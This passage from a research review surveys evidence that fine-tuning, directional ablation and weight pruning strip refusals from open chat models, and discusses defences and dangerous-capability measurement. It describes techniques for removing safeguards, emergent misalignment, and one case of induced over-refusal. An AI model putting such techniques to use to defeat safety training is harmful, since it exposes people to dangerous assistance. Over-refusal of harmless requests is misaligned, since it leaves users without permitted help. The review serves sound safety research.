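Here θₜ is the model after *t* adjustments, θ̄ₜ is the averaged model, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average to keep. Using the averaged model cut the count to 14 on Dolly and 16 on Alpaca, with no safety examples added. The paper attributes this to averaging preserving what the original model knew, but the formula doesn't quite support that explanation. The original model's share of the average is ηᵗ, so with η at 0.25, the value reported as the best compromise, it falls below one part in a million after ten adjustments. Either the benefit comes from smoothing out the last few adjustments, or the method used in the experiments differs from the printed one.

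This overturns only part of the original finding. Kim and colleagues are right that the loss isn't fixed and that a careful user can avoid most of it. But Qi and colleagues had already used the recommended settings for Llama 2, so the "poor choices" must include those settings, and users of GPT-3.5 Turbo could choose only the number of epochs. Tuning the settings also doesn't fully restore the model's original refusal rate. He and colleagues found that the original Llama-2-7b-Chat got past phrase-matching on 0.2% of the same 520 requests, or about one reply, compared with 24 for the best-tuned Dolly model.

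The rate stayed higher in other tests. On AdvBench, the best settings lowered it from 63.5% to 13.3% for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi model of similar size. On a harder set of jailbreak prompts, the rate for Llama 2 fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%, or to 37.3% with averaging. Finding good settings also takes repeated training runs, which Kim and colleagues call cost-inefficient, and the user has to think to test each resulting model for safety.

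Other researchers hold that some conflict between safety and capability is unavoidable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much ability a model can gain without losing safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the weight changes that improve a task tend to point against those that preserve refusals. These findings can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' results if the usual training settings fall well short of the limit. Better training would then help a lot until the model reached that limit.

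### The prompt template

Chatbot deployers wrap each user's message in fixed text called a prompt template, which can include a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and safe. The usual advice is to use the same template for fine-tuning and deployment, so that the inputs in deployment resemble those in training. Lyu and colleagues found that following this advice weakened refusals, and that safety prompts made the problem worse in some cases.

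"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" reports fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and testing it on the paper's own set of 400 harmful requests, with results averaged over three runs. With Meta's recommended safety prompt in both training and testing, fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the top harm score from zero to 18.08%, or about 72 replies. With the safety prompt only in testing, the share was 1.08%, or about 4 replies. Leaving the prompt out of training lowered maths accuracy from 33.5% to 30.0%, but the model scored only 6.5% with the safety prompt before fine-tuning.

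GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved in much the same way. With the safety prompt throughout, its harmful replies rose from 3 to 108 out of 400. With the safety prompt only at deployment, it gave 18, and its maths accuracy was almost the same as before (72.4% against 73.1%). Lyu and colleagues say they don't understand well why this works. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to comply in the setting it trained in, so a new setting restores some of its earlier caution.

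Their results also show that the measured rate of harmful replies depends heavily on the list of test requests. After maths training with a plain template, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 0.26% of the requests in AdvBench and 11.00% of those in the new list. The new list is deliberately harsh because it concentrates on categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail, but testing on AdvBench alone would have made the model look safe. Kim and colleagues' main figures come from AdvBench.

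The fix works only where the business that runs the model also controls the template.

### How steady the measurements are

Many of these experiments ran each configuration once. To check how much that matters, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Scores also changed when they asked the same model the same questions again, and changed more after fine-tuning.

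Still, compliance rose substantially in every combination of open model and dataset. It is unclear whether the two models were instruction-tuned to begin with. The paper describes them that way but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral publish without chat training, which would have refused less often even before fine-tuning.

Qi et al.'s finding that fine-tuning on ordinary data raises harmfulness holds up despite this noise, but their finer comparisons don't. He et al. also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on each full dataset, five times each, and got harmfulness rates of 34.6% for Alpaca and 44.8% for Dolly, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 8.2 points. Qi et al. had reported much lower rates, and in the opposite order, with 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly. The two studies used different test requests and judges, so it's hard to say which figures are closer to the truth,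 and neither dataset is clearly worse than the other.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), the Canadian team that ran the seed experiments, did a larger follow-up study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five ordinary datasets, four of which had answers they could mark right or wrong, and tested the models with 1,840 harmful requests. Harm scores generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was worse on average than at the start, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose harm score began at 27.0%, had improved.

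This is the strongest evidence against a general rule that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. If the recovery is real, Qi and colleagues, who trained for a single epoch, may have tested the models when refusals were near their weakest. But Fraser and colleagues found that compliance stayed high or kept rising over five epochs, and Lyu and colleagues found that it rose with longer training. So it remains unclear how long to train.

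The choice of measure also affects the result. After training on maths, the 8-billion-weight Llama was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another list. Harm scores were also lower than compliance scores, because the models sometimes gave a safe answer without refusing. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those replies unsafe, even though replying "C" to a request for malware gives no help. This raised the harm rate for the 4-billion-weight Qwen from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that replies are coherent before trusting such figures.

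### Methods for users who want to keep refusals

A cooperative user can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. Without safety examples, the fine-tuned model gave 105 harmful replies. It gave 72 with 250 safety examples, 65 with 500, and 73 with 1,000. The original model gave 18.

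Lyu and colleagues got better results with about 2,500 safety examples, which cut Llama 2's harmful replies to their own list of requests from 15.75% to 2.50% when the safety prompt was present during and after training. The protection was weaker for unfamiliar requests. They wrote 100 that begin as a maths problem and end by asking for a post encouraging dangerous behaviour. The original model complied with none, the maths-trained model with 38, and the model also trained on safety examples with 12. When the safety prompt was used only after training, the model complied with 5 requests without safety examples and 4 with them. Each figure comes from a single run, and all 100 requests ask for the same kind of post.

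SafeLoRA, a 2024 method by Hsu and others, needs no extra data. It compares the weights of the chat model with those of the version before safety training and treats the difference as the direction that matters for safety. After LoRA fine-tuning, it projects any weight change that departs too far from that direction back onto it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies, both in percent.

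| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, least harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, maths | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
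| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

For the larger Llama on maths, SafeLoRA cut harmful replies from about 128 to about 59 out of 1,840 and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA, and the same was true of the larger Qwen. The "least harmful" column also makes SafeLoRA look better than it is, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those versions using the same score that the column reports.

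Newer proposals try to control the loss of safety during training. Goel and colleagues adjust the strength of the restraint as training goes on. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues against the common practice of adding an average safety penalty to the training objective, since a good average can hide a group of requests on which the model has become much worse. Its method instead caps the share of safety prompts on which the model gets worse, and the paper reports fewer such regressions than with standard penalties. The cap seems a better target than the average, because Qi and colleagues' models lost refusals unevenly across categories. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes repairing the model after fine-tuning by adding back a set of weight changes associated with safety.

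### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that refusal tests don't measure. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on several unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusal in both cause and effect. It came from training data with a flaw built in, and Fraser and colleagues place this kind of fine-tuning between the harmful kind and fine-tuning on ordinary data such as Alpaca or GSM8K. A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when a user asks for them, while a model with emergent misalignment can give harmful answers to people who didn't ask for anything harmful.

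A test made up entirely of harmful requests could miss changes in how the model treats ordinary ones. Fraser and colleagues found a milder gap between refusing and behaving well when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API. The fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, probably because OpenAI had added safety measures to the service. But some of their replies to requests for hateful content were nastier than anything the original model had written.

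## Why refusal is easy to remove: studies of model internals and theory

Fine-tuning experiments measure how much refusals weaken, but they don't explain why so little training is enough to weaken them. Researchers have investigated this by comparing models token by token before and after safety training, searching inside models for the parts that produce refusals, and working out in theory how a small training set interacts with the much larger one used before it. Most of the evidence comes from Llama 2 and other open models released by mid-2024.

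### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow safety alignment. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

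The opening matters because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Take a request *x* and a harmful answer *h* whose first token is *h₁*. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor without changing the second. The model would then refuse in ordinary tests but would still be likely to finish a harmful answer once one had begun.

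Qi and colleagues first checked whether such a shortcut could work. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, and made every answer begin with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, Llama's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. With only "I apologize", about 14% of answers were still harmful. People who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it, so a base model has learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore produce good test results by teaching the model little more than how to begin one.

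To see whether real safety training had done this, they compared each chat model with its base version. They paired the 330 requests with harmful answers written by a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its refusals, and went through each answer token by token. At position *k* they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

Dₖ = Σᵥ pₖ(v) log [pₖ(v) / qₖ(v)]

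Here pₖ(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token *v* at position *k*, given the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and qₖ(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. For example, suppose only two tokens were possible, one starting a refusal and the other a compliant answer. If the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gave them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 1.14. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would be zero.

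In both pairs of models, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. In a direct test of this, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply to 42.1% of the requests when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied forty.

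Safety training probably isn't the only reason chat and base models differ most at the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues cite work by Lin and others, who found that the difference also shrinks as answers get longer on topics unrelated to safety. Part of the early difference may come from instruction tuning in general, which teaches a model how to open a reply.

The explanation of why safety training stays shallow is persuasive, though. People who write example answers don't write ones that start harmful and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening. Neither stage gives the model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

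Shallow alignment would also help explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the training loss at each token position. The loss and its gradients were largest on the first few tokens, because the chat model gives compliant openings a very low probability. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

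Qi and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for benign fine-tuning. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", whereas the replies in a task dataset usually begin with the answer itself. The first tokens therefore cause large updates to the model even though the data are harmless, and these updates may also disturb the refusal openings. After ten steps on a dataset for writing database queries, the harmfulness rate was already 13.6%, and after more than 600 steps it was 14.9%. For a dataset of dialogue summaries, the figures were 22.1% and 25.5%. The early rise is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

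Two interventions test whether the first tokens cause the problem. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later ones only lightly, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without a penalty. A light penalty on every token left it at 86.2%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning must change the opening tokens to work so quickly. The researchers also trained a version of the chat model to return to a refusal after a harmful start. It resisted attacks that supply the opening of the response well, but harmful fine-tuning still raised its harmfulness rate to 55.2%, so shallow alignment can't be the whole explanation. They made this version by fine-tuning a finished chat model, so it may understate what deeper safety training from the start could achieve.

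*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful grows stronger as the answer goes on, and that researchers can read this signal most clearly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If so, safety training affects more than the first few tokens, but the signal has little effect on the text once the answer has started.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called an activation. In large models, this list is thousands of numbers long. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a particular combination of the numbers, and researchers have found directions that track properties such as sentiment or truth.

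In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction that best controlled refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction from the activations, the models refused far less and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models also refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

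The experiments therefore show an effect both ways, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the direction and refusal. Removing the direction also did little other damage. The modified models scored about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. They estimate that making the change permanent in a 70-billion-weight model costs under $5 in computing.

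In Llama 2, however, refusal did not depend on the direction alone, and the default system prompt evidently restored much of it. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the modified 70-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to 62.9% without a system prompt and to only 4.4% with its default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The 7-billion-weight Llama showed a similar gap (79.9% against 22.6%), while Qwen models were about as compliant with a system prompt as without one.

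Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They concede that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Their experiments change the direction itself, so they can't show that fine-tuning removes refusals the same way. They did link the direction to one kind of jailbreak, though they tested only one string on one small Qwen model. Adding this meaningless string to a request defeated refusals and suppressed the direction. A random string of the same length did not suppress it.

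Later researchers have disputed that a single direction controls refusal, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of their objections. Wollschläger and others (2025) found that refusal depends on "concept cones", regions of several dimensions containing infinitely many directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and others (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the internal signal of harm persists while the model writes a harmful answer.

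*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the others. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper explains this by a core of features that all the kinds share, plus other features that shape the style of each kind. Erasing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

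So "a single direction" is too simple a description of how models represent refusal. But refusal can occupy several dimensions and still be easy to remove. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one dimension was enough to switch off most refusals in many models.

### Safety-critical regions

Refusal might also depend on a small share of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat by how much they mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then isolated the weights that mattered for refusing but not much for following ordinary instructions.

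These weights made up about 3% of the total. When the researchers removed them, the share of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7-billion-weight model. The researchers got a similar result by treating each weight matrix as a sum of simple components and removing about 2.5% of the components.

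Safety is only partly separate from general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety, including those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. A model has to understand a request to refuse it, so the two functions must share some parts of the model. The study tested only Llama 2 chat models, because few other open models at the time had such extensive safety training.

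Fine-tuning might remove refusals so easily because it only has to damage a few weights. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the most safety-relevant weights and then fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past refusal after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
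| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing almost 10% of the weights, about three times the size of the critical region, made no real difference. Freezing two-thirds of the weights helped somewhat after fine-tuning on ten examples and hardly at all after a hundred. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't need to change the weights that support refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that it creates new pathways around them, an idea they take from Lee and others (2024).

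The unfrozen figures are surprisingly high for benign data. He and colleagues, using a stricter judge, got 13.0% from 100 random Alpaca examples. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which explains some of the gap, and their training may also have been harsher. The comparison between frozen and unfrozen runs still holds because both used the same method, but one shouldn't read 94% as the usual effect of 100 ordinary examples.

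### The wrapper account

If fine-tuning can bypass the machinery for refusal, much of that machinery may remain intact. Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and others proposed something similar in 2023 after studying models fine-tuned on artificial tasks with explicitly defined rules. In their account, fine-tuning tends to leave a model's existing abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them.

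Arditi and colleagues cite this study and two others as initial evidence that fine-tuning doesn't greatly alter a model's internal circuitry. In one of the others, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic and then undid the change by rescaling a small number of weights, which showed that the training hadn't removed the model's capacity for toxic behaviour.

For refusal, the account implies that a model can keep its knowledge of how to answer harmful requests after it learns to refuse them, and that it may keep its ability to refuse after further fine-tuning makes it compliant. Lyu and colleagues' results on prompt templates fit the second implication. Llama 2 lost far fewer refusals to maths training when the safety prompt was added only at test time than when it was also used in training. If maths training had erased the ability to refuse, changing the prompt shouldn't have restored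 it.

The evidence for this account is still indirect. Tasks with explicit rules make it easier to check what a model can do, but a chatbot's judgment of whether a request is harmful is much messier, and toxicity isn't the same as refusal. The account is also hard to refute, because a researcher who fails to recover an ability can always say that the wrapper hides it too well. It also doesn't predict how many examples a wrapper needs, so it explains why refusals can disappear without much loss of ability better than it explains why ten examples are enough.

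### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, relate fragility to the amount of data. They argue that a model tends to drift back towards the larger body of text it first learned from, which they call elasticity. They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far it could compress that dataset, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

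Their theorem concerns three datasets. *D₁* is large and stands for the pretraining text, *D₂* is smaller and stands for the safety data, and *D₃* is a still smaller set used for further fine-tuning. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and *l* the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for the model's normalised compression rates on D₁ and D₂. When *k* is very large and *l* very small, the theorem states that

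dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new dataset grows, the model's fit to the safety data changes about *k* times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pretrains on 1 trillion tokens and uses 100 million tokens of safety data. Then *k* is 10,000. If a small fine-tuning set changed the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.00001, the theorem would predict a change of about 0.1 in its fit to the safety data. The constant factor depends on the assumed distributions, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

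To derive the result, Ji and colleagues treat text as strings of zeros and ones and assume that a larger model can capture longer patterns. They also assume that the probabilities in all three datasets follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few outcomes are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters. They call this choice of distribution the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem is that the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, and the last dataset can have far more influence than its size suggests.

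The mathematics has further problems. The paper defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a rise should mean that the model compresses the data better, yet Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as worse performance. The proof also drops a term about as large as its result when calculating the effect on the larger dataset, which leaves the sign of that effect in doubt. Finally, the theorem gives only the ratio between the two changes. By the formula in the proof, the change for the safety data is roughly proportional to 1/k, so both changes should be very small when the new dataset is tiny. The theorem may help explain why a model loses its safety training before its general knowledge, but it doesn't explain how six training steps could undo Llama 2's refusals.

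The experiments are therefore more useful than the proof. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the versions on each other's outputs. Training a later version on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote text that is easier to predict.

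The second set of experiments tested what the researchers call rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of its opposite. The pairs of behaviours were safe and unsafe conversation, and positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour performed better at first, but declined faster when the training reversed and ended up worse. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that were pretrained on more text.

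Based on this evidence, more safety training doesn't reliably protect a model against later harmful training. Yang and colleagues had similarly found that eight models with very different amounts of safety data all ended up equally compliant. But harmful training seems to do more than return a model to its pretrained state. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, while the chat version did so for 87.9% after six training steps on harmful data, though the base model may have scored lower partly because it is worse at following any request.

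### Present methods or refusal itself

Some of this fragility comes from how developers now train models. Refusal doesn't have to depend on the first few tokens, and some training methods already make it depend on them less. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training scheme with standard direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. Averaged over three models, the staged scheme suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer. The paper gives this as the reason the models resisted supplied openings better. Suppressing unsafe text deeper into an answer doesn't guarantee that refusals survive fine-tuning, as the 55.2% harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues' deepened model showed.

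Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. They could make every model comply with harmful requests, scoring above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale while losing no more than a tenth of its general ability. Instruction and preference training seemed to affect resistance in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3, which suggests that the details of training matter.

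Refusal doesn't seem to be the only fragile behaviour. Ji and colleagues' models lost a learned preference for positive film reviews in much the same way. When the researchers reversed the order, training first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, the models rebounded in the other direction. Refusal and these review preferences are both added late, with little data, to a model that has already learned something else from a great deal of text.

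Better training might therefore make refusals much harder to remove, perhaps by building them in earlier or tying them more closely to abilities that an attacker wants to keep. It is much less clear that training could make them impossible to remove. A model that contains the knowledge to answer a harmful request can produce either the answer or a refusal, and anyone who can change its weights can train it to make the answer more likely. These experiments don't prove that this will always be easy. But as long as the knowledge stays in the model, the person fine-tuning it only has to change when the model uses that knowledge, which is much easier than teaching it.

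## What models can still do once refusal is gone

If fine-tuning mainly changes when a model uses its knowledge, the danger of a retrained model depends on how much it knows and how well it can apply that knowledge. Refusal tests can't measure either. Several groups have tried to measure them directly, at first with general benchmarks and later with tests of biology and hacking skills. OpenAI even trained a copy of one of its models to be dangerous before publishing the original's weights.

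### Compliance and competence

A model complies with a request when it tries to fulfil it, and is competent if its answer would work. Most harm scores, including StrongREJECT's, measure compliance, so a wrong answer can score high.

How much an invented answer matters depends on what the user wants. Lermen and colleagues published some replies from their retrained 70-billion-weight model, including a newspaper-style article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. The article cites a ten-year study led by a "Dr. John Smith", which looks invented. That isn't a problem for someone who wants disinformation, but someone who wanted working malware would find that an invented answer failed as soon as they tried it. A judge might still score both replies equally high.

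A harm score can even go up because a model has got worse, as with the single-letter replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a judge mark as unsafe. To measure how coherent the replies were, the team calculated their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. For a reply of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is higher for text that is harder for GPT-2 to predict, and it would be 10 if GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one in ten. Across versions of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the harmfulness rate rose with perplexity, and the team concluded that the judge was scoring lost ability as lost safety. Perplexity is a crude measure for one-letter replies, but the team had already reached the same view by reading the replies.

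Those models had received only ordinary fine-tuning. Models can also lose much of their ability when people remove refusals on purpose and keep whichever training run gives the highest harm score, as Hossain and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. Few people with a harmful project would choose such a model, so a harm score is weak evidence of danger unless it comes with a measure of ability.

### General ability before and after

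Lermen and colleagues gave their models two general tests before and after removing refusals. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag requires the model to pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. Llama 2-Chat 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, differences too small to count as an improvement. The 7B and 13B models scored about the same as before. Arditi and colleagues' models also kept most of their general ability after losing the refusal direction.

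Both of Lermen's tests are multiple-choice, which can hide a real loss of ability. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models of several sizes, asked them 100 harmless open-ended trivia questions, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the answers. The fine-tuned versions typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, although their multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous biology had barely changed. The loss was smaller in the larger models. Models that lost their refusals by erasing the refusal direction, without any training, answered about as well as before.

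The scoring of the multiple-choice test probably explains part of the difference. Dombrowski's team looked only at the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as its first token and took the most likely letter as its answer, so a model could score well and still write badly. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the quality of the written answers, so the harmful content of the training data probably wasn't the cause. A short round of training on a narrow set of examples may make a model write worse in general, whatever the examples are about. The size of the loss is uncertain with a hundred questions and a single judge, but the loss recurred across models.

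Cheap fine-tuning seems to leave a model's knowledge in place but make the model somewhat worse at expressing it, especially if the model is small.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI built their toolkit to let developers and researchers measure a model with and without its safeguards. They call a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests its "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

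The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and check the replies against answers from experts. The team knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore multiply two easier measurements:

E = a × c

safety gap = E(after removal) − E(before removal)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and the letter-probability method gets an answer even from a model that would refuse. The second number, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, as judged by StrongREJECT. The team used a language model to write 283 of these requests on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516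 on cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's web summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), instead describes the biology requests as WMDP questions that the team rephrased to be open-ended. If so, both numbers would cover much the same material. If the requests were written separately, as the paper reports, a model could know the answers to the WMDP questions and comply with the requests, yet not know how to fulfil them.

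The toolkit supports ten models: five from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with between 0.5 and 72 billion. As released, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, although the 70-billion-weight version complied much more often. With safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. The safety gap therefore widened as the models got bigger, and the Qwen models followed the same pattern.

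If accuracy stays the same while compliance rises from *c₀* to *c₁*, the gap is *a*(*c₁* − *c₀*), so it grows with accuracy. For example, if compliance rose from 4% to 90% in both the smallest and the largest Llama, the gap would be about 0.47 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.86) and about 0.73 for the largest (0.85 × 0.86), because the larger model is more accurate. For the released versions, *E* stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size, so someone who tested only those could conclude that a model with 405 billion weights was about as safe as one with a billion.

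The values of *E* are harder to interpret than the trend. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that *E* overstates the danger if models are less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins.

Accuracy on single questions could also understate the effect of model size on long tasks, because a modest difference per question can become a large one over many steps. If a task had ten steps and a model got each one right independently at the WMDP rates, the smallest Llama would complete it about once in 400 attempts and the largest about once in five. This is only a rough indication, since real steps aren't independent and a user can ask again when something fails.

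The result for the largest model is the least certain, because the team couldn't retrain it with the toolkit on their eight GPUs and fine-tuned a compressed copy separately instead. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that their small training sets may not bring out everything a model can do.

More fundamentally, the toolkit is limited to testing for what a model already knows. Someone with money and expertise could also train the model in the skills they need.

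### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI tried to simulate such a person before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. It removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

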